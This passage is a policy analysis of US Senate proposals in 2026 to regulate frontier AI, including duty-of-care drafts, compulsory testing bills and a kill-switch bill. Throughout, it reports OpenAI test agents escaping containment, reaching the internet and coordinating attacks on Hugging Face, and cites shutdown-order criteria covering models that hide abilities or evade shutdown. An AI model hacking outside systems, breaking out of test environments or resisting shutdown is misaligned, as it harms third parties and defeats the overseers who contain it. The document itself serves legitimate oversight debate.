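Sanders was already making the case for a ban when Coxon gave him better testimony for it, though his announcement sounded much more like a reply. He said on 9 September that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", and that this was why he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had joined him on the ban the week before, and Hajdari wrote that Coxon's exit followed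 a new push in Congress to outlaw superintelligence. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* recalls that Sanders had also written to three AI chief executives asking them to stop building, using their own public statements against them.

Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. He chose three speakers:

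- Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate;
- Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution;
- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

Sanders scheduled nobody from the large AI companies. The Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023 had included technology executives and asked them which rules they could accept. Sanders's choice kept the industry from framing the problem, but all three of his speakers were already worried about AI, so senators who wanted to hear the other side would have to look elsewhere. The Next Web pointed out that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring systems, had discovered the agents on the German wiki. Cotra's evidence was therefore useful even to senators who didn't care about forecasts of extinction.

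Proposals for compulsory testing were older still. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced one almost a year earlier, on 29 September 2025, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that members of both chambers introduced more in July 2026.

### The letters to OpenAI

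Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September and announced an investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence". Axios reported that he was responding to the findings OpenAI had published in August about the Hugging Face breach. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff knew agents were misbehaving, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report.

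Hawley gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and also demanded internal communications, technical records and the reasoning behind executives' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He thought OpenAI had given too little help to METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations that had investigated the breach. He asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", and raised the possibility of agents hacking banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure.

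Hawley named a technical report as his reason for the investigation, but his letter also mentioned the Anthropic researchers. He wrote that he would also look at "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. This was inaccurate, because Hubinger had given the figure as his own estimate and Coxon had given none. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* said that Hawley was launching the inquiry in light of the concerns Coxon had raised. The letter came a day after the thread, but the 16 detailed questions about the report probably took longer than a day to prepare. Hawley more likely had the inquiry under way already and added the warnings because they were topical.

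The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argued that Hawley's involvement made the pressure on OpenAI bipartisan. It said the pressure had previously come from Democrats and state officials, including 42 attorneys general who had opened a broader investigation. But the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had already joined his Democratic counterpart in asking OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August. Hawley went further by opening a formal investigation and demanding documents, though his letter was not a subpoena and did not legally compel OpenAI to produce them.

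In OpenAI's immediate response, spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and that the company had already published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). No public report describes a formal answer to the 16 questions by the 1 October deadline.

Casar's experience suggests that senators might not get full answers from OpenAI. He led House Democrats in sending the company 23 questions on 10 August. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that key questions remained unanswered, even after investigators' reports had shown about 1,200 agents coordinating on a message board and some 700 attacking Hugging Face. The Next Web wrote that Hawley's best questions would now be who authorised the tests to resume on 8 July, and whom staff told after they saw an agent reach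 the internet in late May. OpenAI's own timeline had already established most of the other facts.

Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on the same day and did not mention Coxon. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), published by the senator's office, presents the letter as a response to reporting by The New York Times. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had allegedly restricted the outside investigation to a single week of data, that it had told no one its agents had used the German wiki and perhaps other sites, and that it had then released GPT-6 Astra while admitting that this model was harder to monitor.

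Blumenthal asked seven questions and set a deadline of 24 September. He first asked for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He had noticed an OpenAI employee's remark in Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. He also asked whether OpenAI's safety committee had made recommendations that the board or the company had rejected. Unlike Hawley, he used his letter to call for a specific rule, "mandatory independent auditing", and said the bill he and Hawley had introduced would require it.

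Van Hollen made a narrower request on 10 September. Citing the Hugging Face attack, he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing the safety of OpenAI's models.

These letters became linked to the warnings partly through a headline. On 10 September the Indian newspaper Business Standard ran *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The short Reuters text beneath it covered Hawley's inquiry and OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules, but quoted no senator calling for rules and mentioned neither Coxon nor Hubinger. Another Indian paper carried the Hawley story under a headline that matched it, Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Rozen's longer story confirms that the first headline was true of the week as a whole. But anyone who read that headline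 with the Reuters text would conclude that the Anthropic researchers had prompted Hawley's inquiry and that OpenAI was only echoing the Senate in asking for rules.

### Gallego's select committee

Gallego asked Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to establish a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress, in January 2027. A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject, usually with members from several permanent committees. Gallego wanted both parties to share its membership and leadership. The committee would have subpoena power, so it could compel companies to testify, whereas Hawley could only send a letter. It would also have to recommend legislation. Gallego's proposed subjects included national security, jobs, children, elections and data centres' energy use.

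The argument for it is that no single Senate committee is responsible for all of AI. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing office. Hawley's subcommittee is part of the Homeland Security committee, and Murray's committee handles spending. Each one's staff must learn the subject from scratch, and a company can face overlapping questions from all three.

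The main objection is that a new panel might take some jurisdiction from permanent committees, which value the power to summon witnesses, rewrite bills and decide which ones go forward. The reported complaints came from the House, where Lieu had privately pitched a similar committee to Democratic leaders. Solender wrote that some members had "privately bristled" at a possible clash with existing committees, though most of his sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. LaCasse, citing Politico, also wrote that resistance would likely come from Democrats on committees that already handle AI.

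Gallego's version would presumably meet the same resistance in the Senate. He asked only for recommendations, which suggests that the permanent committees would still write the bills. That makes the proposal less threatening to their chairs but easier to ignore. Schumer tried something similar when he was majority leader. In 2024, his bipartisan working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News. Subpoena power would help Gallego's committee investigate better than that group could, but it would not win more votes for a bill.

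### Doubters

Some Democrats thought the alarm was misplaced. "I think he's wrong", the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender about Coxon, adding that people who make "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. That criticism is more about earlier predictions than about Anthropic's evidence, and the lawmaker conceded that Congress needed to understand AI better. Although the lawmaker did not share Gallego's urgency, they favoured a select committee because it would be "a waste" for other committees' staff to study AI at length when a new panel could do the work.

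Writing from the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws. They suspected that the real reason for talk of a slowdown was the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending heavily.

President Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing to China, according to Tuoi Tre News. On 14 September, the day Coons appeared on CNN, Trump dismissed the danger in a series of posts and called himself the country's "hoax buster".

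## The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune plan for federal oversight of the gravest risks

At a Senate hearing on 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon resigned, Amy Klobuchar said that she and John Thune would advance legislation on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), aides said the new bill built on one about AI innovation and accountability that the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress. The earlier bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

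Ted Cruz, as chairman of the Commerce Committee, could give the new bill a markup. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported over the summer that he was considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July. He had told Politico in June that he would choose the bills after seeing "what bipartisan agreement and consensus can be reached". He later cancelled the markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

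Anthropic may have caused some of the delay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, a brief summary of Punchbowl News reporting that apparently dates from the summer, says that disagreements with the company put a near-complete agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to make developers publicly disclose their systems' risks. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power (an injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something). This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, but it suggests that the talks were already difficult before they drew public attention.

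### The reported provisions

The senators kept their draft private, and most of what is known about it comes from two Reuters stories by Courtney Rozen, whose unnamed sources were Senate aides, lobbyists and one other person close to the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 11 September 2026) described the duty on developers and the power to block a model. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 14 September 2026) added the commerce secretary's role. The negotiators were still debating all of these provisions.

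| Provision | Who described it to Reuters | What remained open or unreported |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care for developers | Two Senate aides | What counts as "reasonable" |
| "Catastrophic risks" as the harm to prevent | One Senate aide | Which risks qualify |
| The commerce secretary's power to request proof of precautions | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | What proof would be enough |
| Government auditors who test products themselves | The same aide and lobbyist | Whether any test would be compulsory |
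| A federal power to block a model's release | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks | How much power the government would have |
| A role for the federal courts | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | Whether a judge would rule before or after the block |
| Limits on state enforcement | Two Senate aides, and later another lobbyist | Which state laws would give way |

Lobbyists often describe a draft to influence it, and an aide speaks for only one of the three offices. The plan's main outline is fairly well supported, because several people described it and Klobuchar's public statement agrees with part of it, but the details are less certain.

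The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. Under this capability-based regulation, the rules depend on what a model can do, not on its use or its maker's size. Rozen named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. She did not report how the government would decide which models were capable enough. This matters because the Congressional Research Service had already warned that officials could define the category too narrowly under the president's voluntary scheme.

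### Duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and doctors owe one to their patients. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person sues and has to show that the defendant owed the duty and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused a real loss. Because the law does not list the required steps in advance, a court decides afterwards what a reasonable person would have done.

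American judges have tried to make "reasonable" more exact. The best-known attempt is Judge Learned Hand's in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that running a hacking test with a faulty barrier to the internet carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100,000. Checking the barrier might take two engineers a day, which costs far less, so a company that skips the check is negligent.

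The formula works when people roughly agree on P, but they do not agree on it for the dangers that Coxon and Hubinger described. A company that accepted Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction would have to take almost any precaution, including stopping work, while one that put the chance near zero could do very little and still call itself reasonable. Whoever applies the "duty of care" standard would therefore have to decide how large the risk is. Under the reported draft, that would be the commerce secretary first and possibly a judge later.

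Courts often look at what other firms in the same trade do, but that could be a poor guide when there are only a handful of frontier developers, all under pressure to keep up with one another. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A federal AI law could allow the same reasoning, or rule it out by defining "reasonable" as whatever the leading companies already do. Reuters could not determine which approach the senators were leaning toward.

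Unlike ordinary negligence law, the reported draft would let the secretary ask for proof before anyone had been hurt. That is sensible for catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns in a lawsuit, so the threat of one gives it no extra reason to prevent harm beyond that amount, and after the worst outcome nobody would be left to sue. Rozen reported nothing about the penalty for breaching the duty or about whether injured people could sue.

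### Proof, auditors and the courts

If the secretary doubted a developer's precautions, the secretary could require the developer to show that they were reasonable. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the product. The Commerce Department already tests models under voluntary agreements, but under the bill companies could no longer opt out. As Rozen's sources described them, however, both powers are discretionary, so a secretary could lawfully choose never to use them.

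If the government judged a model unsafe, it could try to block the release, and the company could go to federal court. The reports are consistent with two different procedures. In one, officials would need an injunction from a judge, and the company could release the model unless they got one. In the other, officials would ban the release themselves, and the model would stay off the market while the company sued to lift the ban. A few weeks' delay is expensive in this industry, so the side that had to wait for the judge would be in a much weaker position.

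In early October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quoted Cruz as favouring a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. He seems to have wanted courts to have real influence, though he may have meant expert evaluators instead. Developers had a reason to want a court involved, because Anthropic could contest the June shutdown of its two models only in private talks. A judge would also make it harder for an administration to use a safety law against a company it disliked.

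The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons. Whether Congress should override state law was one of the most contested questions in the debate.

Even a strict version of this bill might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A power to block releases would not have applied to the research prototype that carried out most of the breach, since OpenAI never planned to release it. A duty to design safe "products" might not have covered the prototype either. The damage was also not catastrophic. Cruz's post on X mentioned biological and nuclear threats but not loss of control, though the bill's final text might have been broader.

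### The senators' case for it

Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could "put guardrails around those types of more consequential threats" and do so "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". The rival American politicians usually have in mind is China. His claim is plausible because the bill is narrow. The duty would apply to about three companies, and only for their most capable models, so a start-up building a customer service bot would be exempt. A general duty also lets engineers choose their methods, whereas a detailed rulebook might be obsolete before the agency finished writing it.

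Thune's "in any way" goes too far, because a power to block models would be useless if it never delayed one. A better argument is that delays would be rare and worth accepting. If an American model helped someone build a biological weapon, the political reaction would probably slow American developers far more than an audit would.

Klobuchar put more weight on checking, telling Reuters in a statement that the legislation would include "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". That summer, OpenAI had written, and partly redacted, its own account of the Hugging Face breach. Officials who can run a model themselves don't have to rely on the company's account. Government scientists also have secret knowledge that most company testers lack, such as which steps in building a nuclear weapon are hard.

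### The charge of self-policing

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 14 September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the talks and said these risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies.

The reported draft included government auditors and a power to block models, but it left enough to discretion to make this complaint understandable. A developer would decide for itself what was reasonable until the secretary chose to ask. The president, who appoints the secretary, was calling fears about AI a hoax. Under such an administration, the government might never send auditors, while the states would already have lost the power to enforce some of their own laws.

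That same week, safety groups said they wanted, at minimum, enforceable standards written by the government, mandatory audits by independent assessors, and freedom for states to set stricter rules than Congress does. The reported draft did not clearly meet any of these demands, though its audits might have come close to what the groups wanted.

Anthropic's objection is harder to assess. If the Punchbowl account is right, the company opposed giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions, which would have been one of the bill's strongest checks on self-policing. A company could distrust an agency that had recently shut down its models and still want the public to see every developer's risks. But disclosure would also burden Anthropic less than an injunction, and the company already published a good deal about its models.

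The negotiators did not publicly answer the critics in detail. Thune's spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters on the talks, and Cruz's did not respond in time. Klobuchar's statement comes closest to an answer, because a bill "requiring" developers to work with government experts would leave less to the companies than her critics feared. It also sounds stricter than the discretionary powers that the aide and the lobbyist described. Either the three senators had not agreed on this point or Klobuchar was describing the bill she hoped for. Judging by the reported terms, the critics were largely right about the risk. A small change in wording to make the tests automatic for every covered model could have met much of their objection.

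### Maria Cantwell's role

Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would normally lead her party's side in negotiating a bill there, but Klobuchar did so instead. Reuters reported that Cantwell had "weighed in" on the legislation. Roll Call specified on 15 September that she had given feedback in the past but was not part of the negotiations.

Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have sent the bill to the floor without Cantwell's support. There it would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party, and Klobuchar's was only one. Democrats who did not follow AI closely would have looked to Cantwell for guidance and taken her opposition as a sign that the bill was weak.

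Cantwell disagreed with the negotiators mainly about who should run the tests. She wrote on X that meaningful legislation would have scientists at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's laboratories include those that design American nuclear warheads, so they have expertise that the Commerce Department's small testing office lacks. She also opposed a light-touch approach, and displacing state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a Senate speech on 15 September, she urged colleagues to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants".

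On 7 October Cantwell published an alternative, a set of six principles without legislative text. It goes further than the reported draft at several points. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, would write safety standards for frontier models. The standards would have to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a release from its Democratic members, says no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

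Under Cantwell's plan a developer would need a pass before releasing a model, whereas under the reported draft it could release one unless the government stepped in. If officials were too busy, short of staff or uninterested to act, a model could therefore be released under the draft. Cantwell's plan would hold it back, which is safer but could leave a harmless model waiting months for an auditor.

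A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that officials with national security expertise might test whether a model can help design a weapon, while outside testers might be better placed to find out whether agents deceive their operators or break out of a test. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, including unsafe recursive self-improvement. The framework did not set penalties, which the aide said could be civil or criminal and would be worked out as the principles became one or more bills.

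This was stricter than Cantwell's position earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill by the Indiana Republican Todd Young for voluntary testing standards. She also had less reason than Cruz to hurry, because if Democrats won the Senate in November, she would probably regain the committee chair and could then write the bill herself.

### From momentum to standstill

On 10 September, Gold reported that the three senators might introduce their bill the following week, and the plan looked closer to success than at any time since July. The next day, however, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far the legislation should go and that Cantwell had posted her concerns on X. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year.

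On Monday 14 September, it still seemed that the talks might advance within the week. But Trump said that day that existing powers over the companies were enough, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. The bill did not yet have a majority in either chamber, let alone enough votes to override a veto.

By Tuesday, Thune and Cruz sounded doubtful about their bill's chances. Thune called it the "right approach" but questioned whether it would get "any traction" with so much else going on. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup and asked whether there would be bipartisan agreement. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote in the time available. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

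Everett and Gold (2026) wrote on Wednesday in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who was promoting his own narrower bill, told them that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that without agreement between the parties "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", and added, "I'm frustrated by that." It was no longer clear that the senators could even introduce a bill before November.

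Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, and the dispute with Cantwell over testing supports his explanation. Trump's opposition probably mattered at least as much. It gave Republicans little reason to take a difficult vote and Democrats little reason to accept limits on state laws in return for a federal standard that the president might refuse to sign or his officials might refuse to use. The Senate also expected to sit for only about three weeks before the election, which made both problems worse.

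### October to early December

Thune, Cantwell and Cruz had not visibly changed their positions by early October. Thune still said he was working on an AI bill, Cantwell was still outside the negotiations, and Cruz was still saying that any federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

Separately, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to cyberattacks that use AI. Clayton also chairs a White House task force on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Both officials could act under existing law, without a vote in Congress.

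There is no public record of Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune resuming their talks between then and early December, or of the lame-duck markup that Cruz had mentioned. As far as is publicly known, they never published a text or introduced a bill. With so little of the session left, they would almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

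## Bills for compulsory testing and shutdown powers

While Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiated in private, the sponsors of three other Senate bills pressed for votes. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a new board in the Commerce Department to set standards for such models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted developers to build an off switch into their models.

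| Bill | Duty on developers | Enforcer | Penalty | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data and the model itself on request | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | No recorded action since its referral to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
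| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Give reviewers access 45 days before release; adopt safety plans; report incidents | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | None reported | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Build in a way to shut the model down | None reported; the companies would hold the switch | None reported | Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September |

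### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

S. 2938 is the oldest of the three. The text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Engineers usually estimate that total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model, and D the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion adjustable values would cross the line after about 17 trillion fragments. The frontier models of 2026 almost certainly exceed it.

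A threshold like this is easy to apply, because developers know how much computing they have used, but it is a crude measure of danger. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law, so the original threshold would probably stay in place for years.

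Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a new testing programme and supply whatever the secretary needed for it. That could include the training data and the model's weights, the values set in training that are needed to run a copy. A developer could not release the model until it complied. The programme would offer classified tests by people as skilled as real attackers, and would arrange independent outside assessments where feasible.

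S. 2938 is mainly a way of collecting evidence, and it does not require a model to pass the tests. A company could hand over everything, be told that its model would help an amateur make nerve gas, and release the model the next day without breaking this law. The secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with yearly updates, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Remarkably for a bill sponsored by a Missouri Republican, these would include "potential nationalization".

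Some of the definitions are loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. This does little harm in a bill about gathering data, but it would matter a good deal if a later law attached penalties to the same definition.

The minimum fine comes to $365 million over a year. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares, and a company with a valuable model ready might decide to pay it. But the bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much higher.

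LegisLetter's page tracking the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's referral to the committee that Cruz chairs. The idea has attracted at least one other Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. A long draft bill from her office has two sections with the same titles as the main sections of S. 2938.

### The case for outside testing

When they introduced the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to Senator Hawley's office. A year later, in a letter to congressional leaders that Solender obtained in mid-September, they wrote that the summer's break-ins, in which swarms of agents hacked into public websites, had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They asked for a vote, saying that industry-led evaluations "are not enough".

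OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach supports the case for these bills. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides who sees the results, and loses money if a bad result delays a release. An outside examiner might also have let OpenAI's test continue after the June alarm, but it would have had no product of its own to release.

Hawley kept arguing for this after the Senate's attention had moved elsewhere. He wrote in The Washington Post on 29 September that, for national security, models should undergo compulsory testing before release, and said he was planning a bill on AI companies' liability, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

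Outside testing creates risks that the sponsors did not address in their letter. The Energy Department would have to run hacking tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. It could also end up holding copies of the country's most valuable models, which would attract thieves, and the bill sets no rules for guarding those copies. The department's laboratories are a sensible place for the programme because they have kept nuclear weapons secrets for decades, but Congress would do better to write the security requirements into the law.

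On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Schumer to ask for more than testing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter as ARI (2026) and signed it alongside consumer groups such as Public Citizen, AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individuals included Alexander Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman.

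The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They mainly called for the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and allow states to pass stricter laws. They described companies' voluntary disclosures as progress that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

S. 2938 only partly meets these demands. It would make evaluation compulsory and contains no clause overriding state law, but it leaves binding standards to a later Congress. Its sponsors could reply that legislators should find out what the models do before writing standards for them. The coalition would presumably answer that there was already enough evidence from the summer to begin.

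### Kennedy's emergency button

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that senators expected none of the AI bills then in circulation to move. The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it by objecting. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

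Kennedy said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he told the Senate that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which in the worst case could leave a model beyond effective human control. This worry was closer to Hubinger's than the biological and nuclear threats Cruz wrote about.

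Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. He said an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". According to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026), he also warned that hasty action could kill innovation. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay.

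The example of the doctors depends on which models the bill covers. The Express Tribune refers to developers of "advanced" systems, and Anadolu Agency to superintelligent ones. If the bill covers only superintelligence, it applies to neither a prescription checker nor any model now on sale. If "advanced" means the models of 2026, Paul has a point about hospitals that build their software on one of them, although a short definition could put the duty on the model's developer alone. A hospital can already stop using a program that gives bad advice. An off switch is easy to provide for such software, and the hard engineering problem arises only with a system that might resist being shut down.

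Paul's call for study is more persuasive than his example, but a congressional committee would be poorly suited to carry out that study. Its members could summon witnesses and read documents but could not test a model. S. 2938 would supply the facts Paul said he wanted by compelling the companies, though he might not have accepted that either.

Kennedy's bill leaves out the most disputed part of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The House bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would also let the government order a shutdown. The text from Lieu's office is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the sponsors were working on the idea before the public knew of the incident that made it famous.

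FindLaw, a legal information site, describes the conditions for such an order. The head of the Homeland Security Department, together with the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, could slow or stop a model that:

- had caused ten or more deaths or over $100 million in damage;
- was hiding its abilities or evading shutdown;
- threatened national security or was plainly out of control.

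Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups behind the September letter, made the supporters' case for the technical duty in a statement published by Representative Lieu's office. He said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that gets out of control. Kennedy's version would fill that gap without giving officials a new power over private companies, but it would leave the shutdown decision to the companies, which lose revenue when a model is turned off.

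### Warner's AI Safety Board

Warner had been publishing bills on AI since the summer. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) released in July would have created an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill defined a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This capability-based definition avoids the main weakness of the computing threshold in S. 2938, but someone has to measure a model's performance before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

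By September the proposal had become one for an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored the bill.

Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported that Warner planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass his bill, which did not yet have a number but which his office identified as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He made the request on 29 September, the same day that President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, and Cruz objected. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore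 (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

On the Senate floor, Warner said the request was "as pared down as possible" and that no member of either party he had spoken to doubted the need to act. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might also miss the related problems of jobs, liability and national security. Schatz asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would "voluntarily regulate themselves" or maximise the value of those sales. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to the incidents the companies had disclosed in recent weeks and credited them for some of their responses.

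Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety. He gave four reasons for objecting:

1. The bill would put too much authority in the hands of the board and the Commerce Department, where he would prefer a role for independent judges.
2. A federal standard also had to deal with the differing state laws.
3. The country was in an economic and ideological race with China.
4. Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and a sound bill needed both parties.

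The first is the most serious. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with little explanation, and in August Warner and four colleagues called the administration's standards opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). He was now proposing to give the same department more power. Published standards would limit arbitrary decisions, and a right to appeal to a court would limit them further. Cruz could have asked for that right as an amendment.

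The objection about state laws was a demand that the bill override them in return, which Warner's bill apparently did not do. Warner had already answered the objection about China in a 15 September interview, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), where he argued that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race.

Cruz's complaint about haste and closed doors was weaker. He was right that senators would have had no chance to amend the bill, because unanimous consent skips the committee stage. But he chaired the committee that could have considered it, he had cancelled a markup of AI bills in July, and his own draft was still secret. He told the Senate he was still working on that draft with Thune and Klobuchar, hours after Everett and Gold had reported that the talks had stalled.

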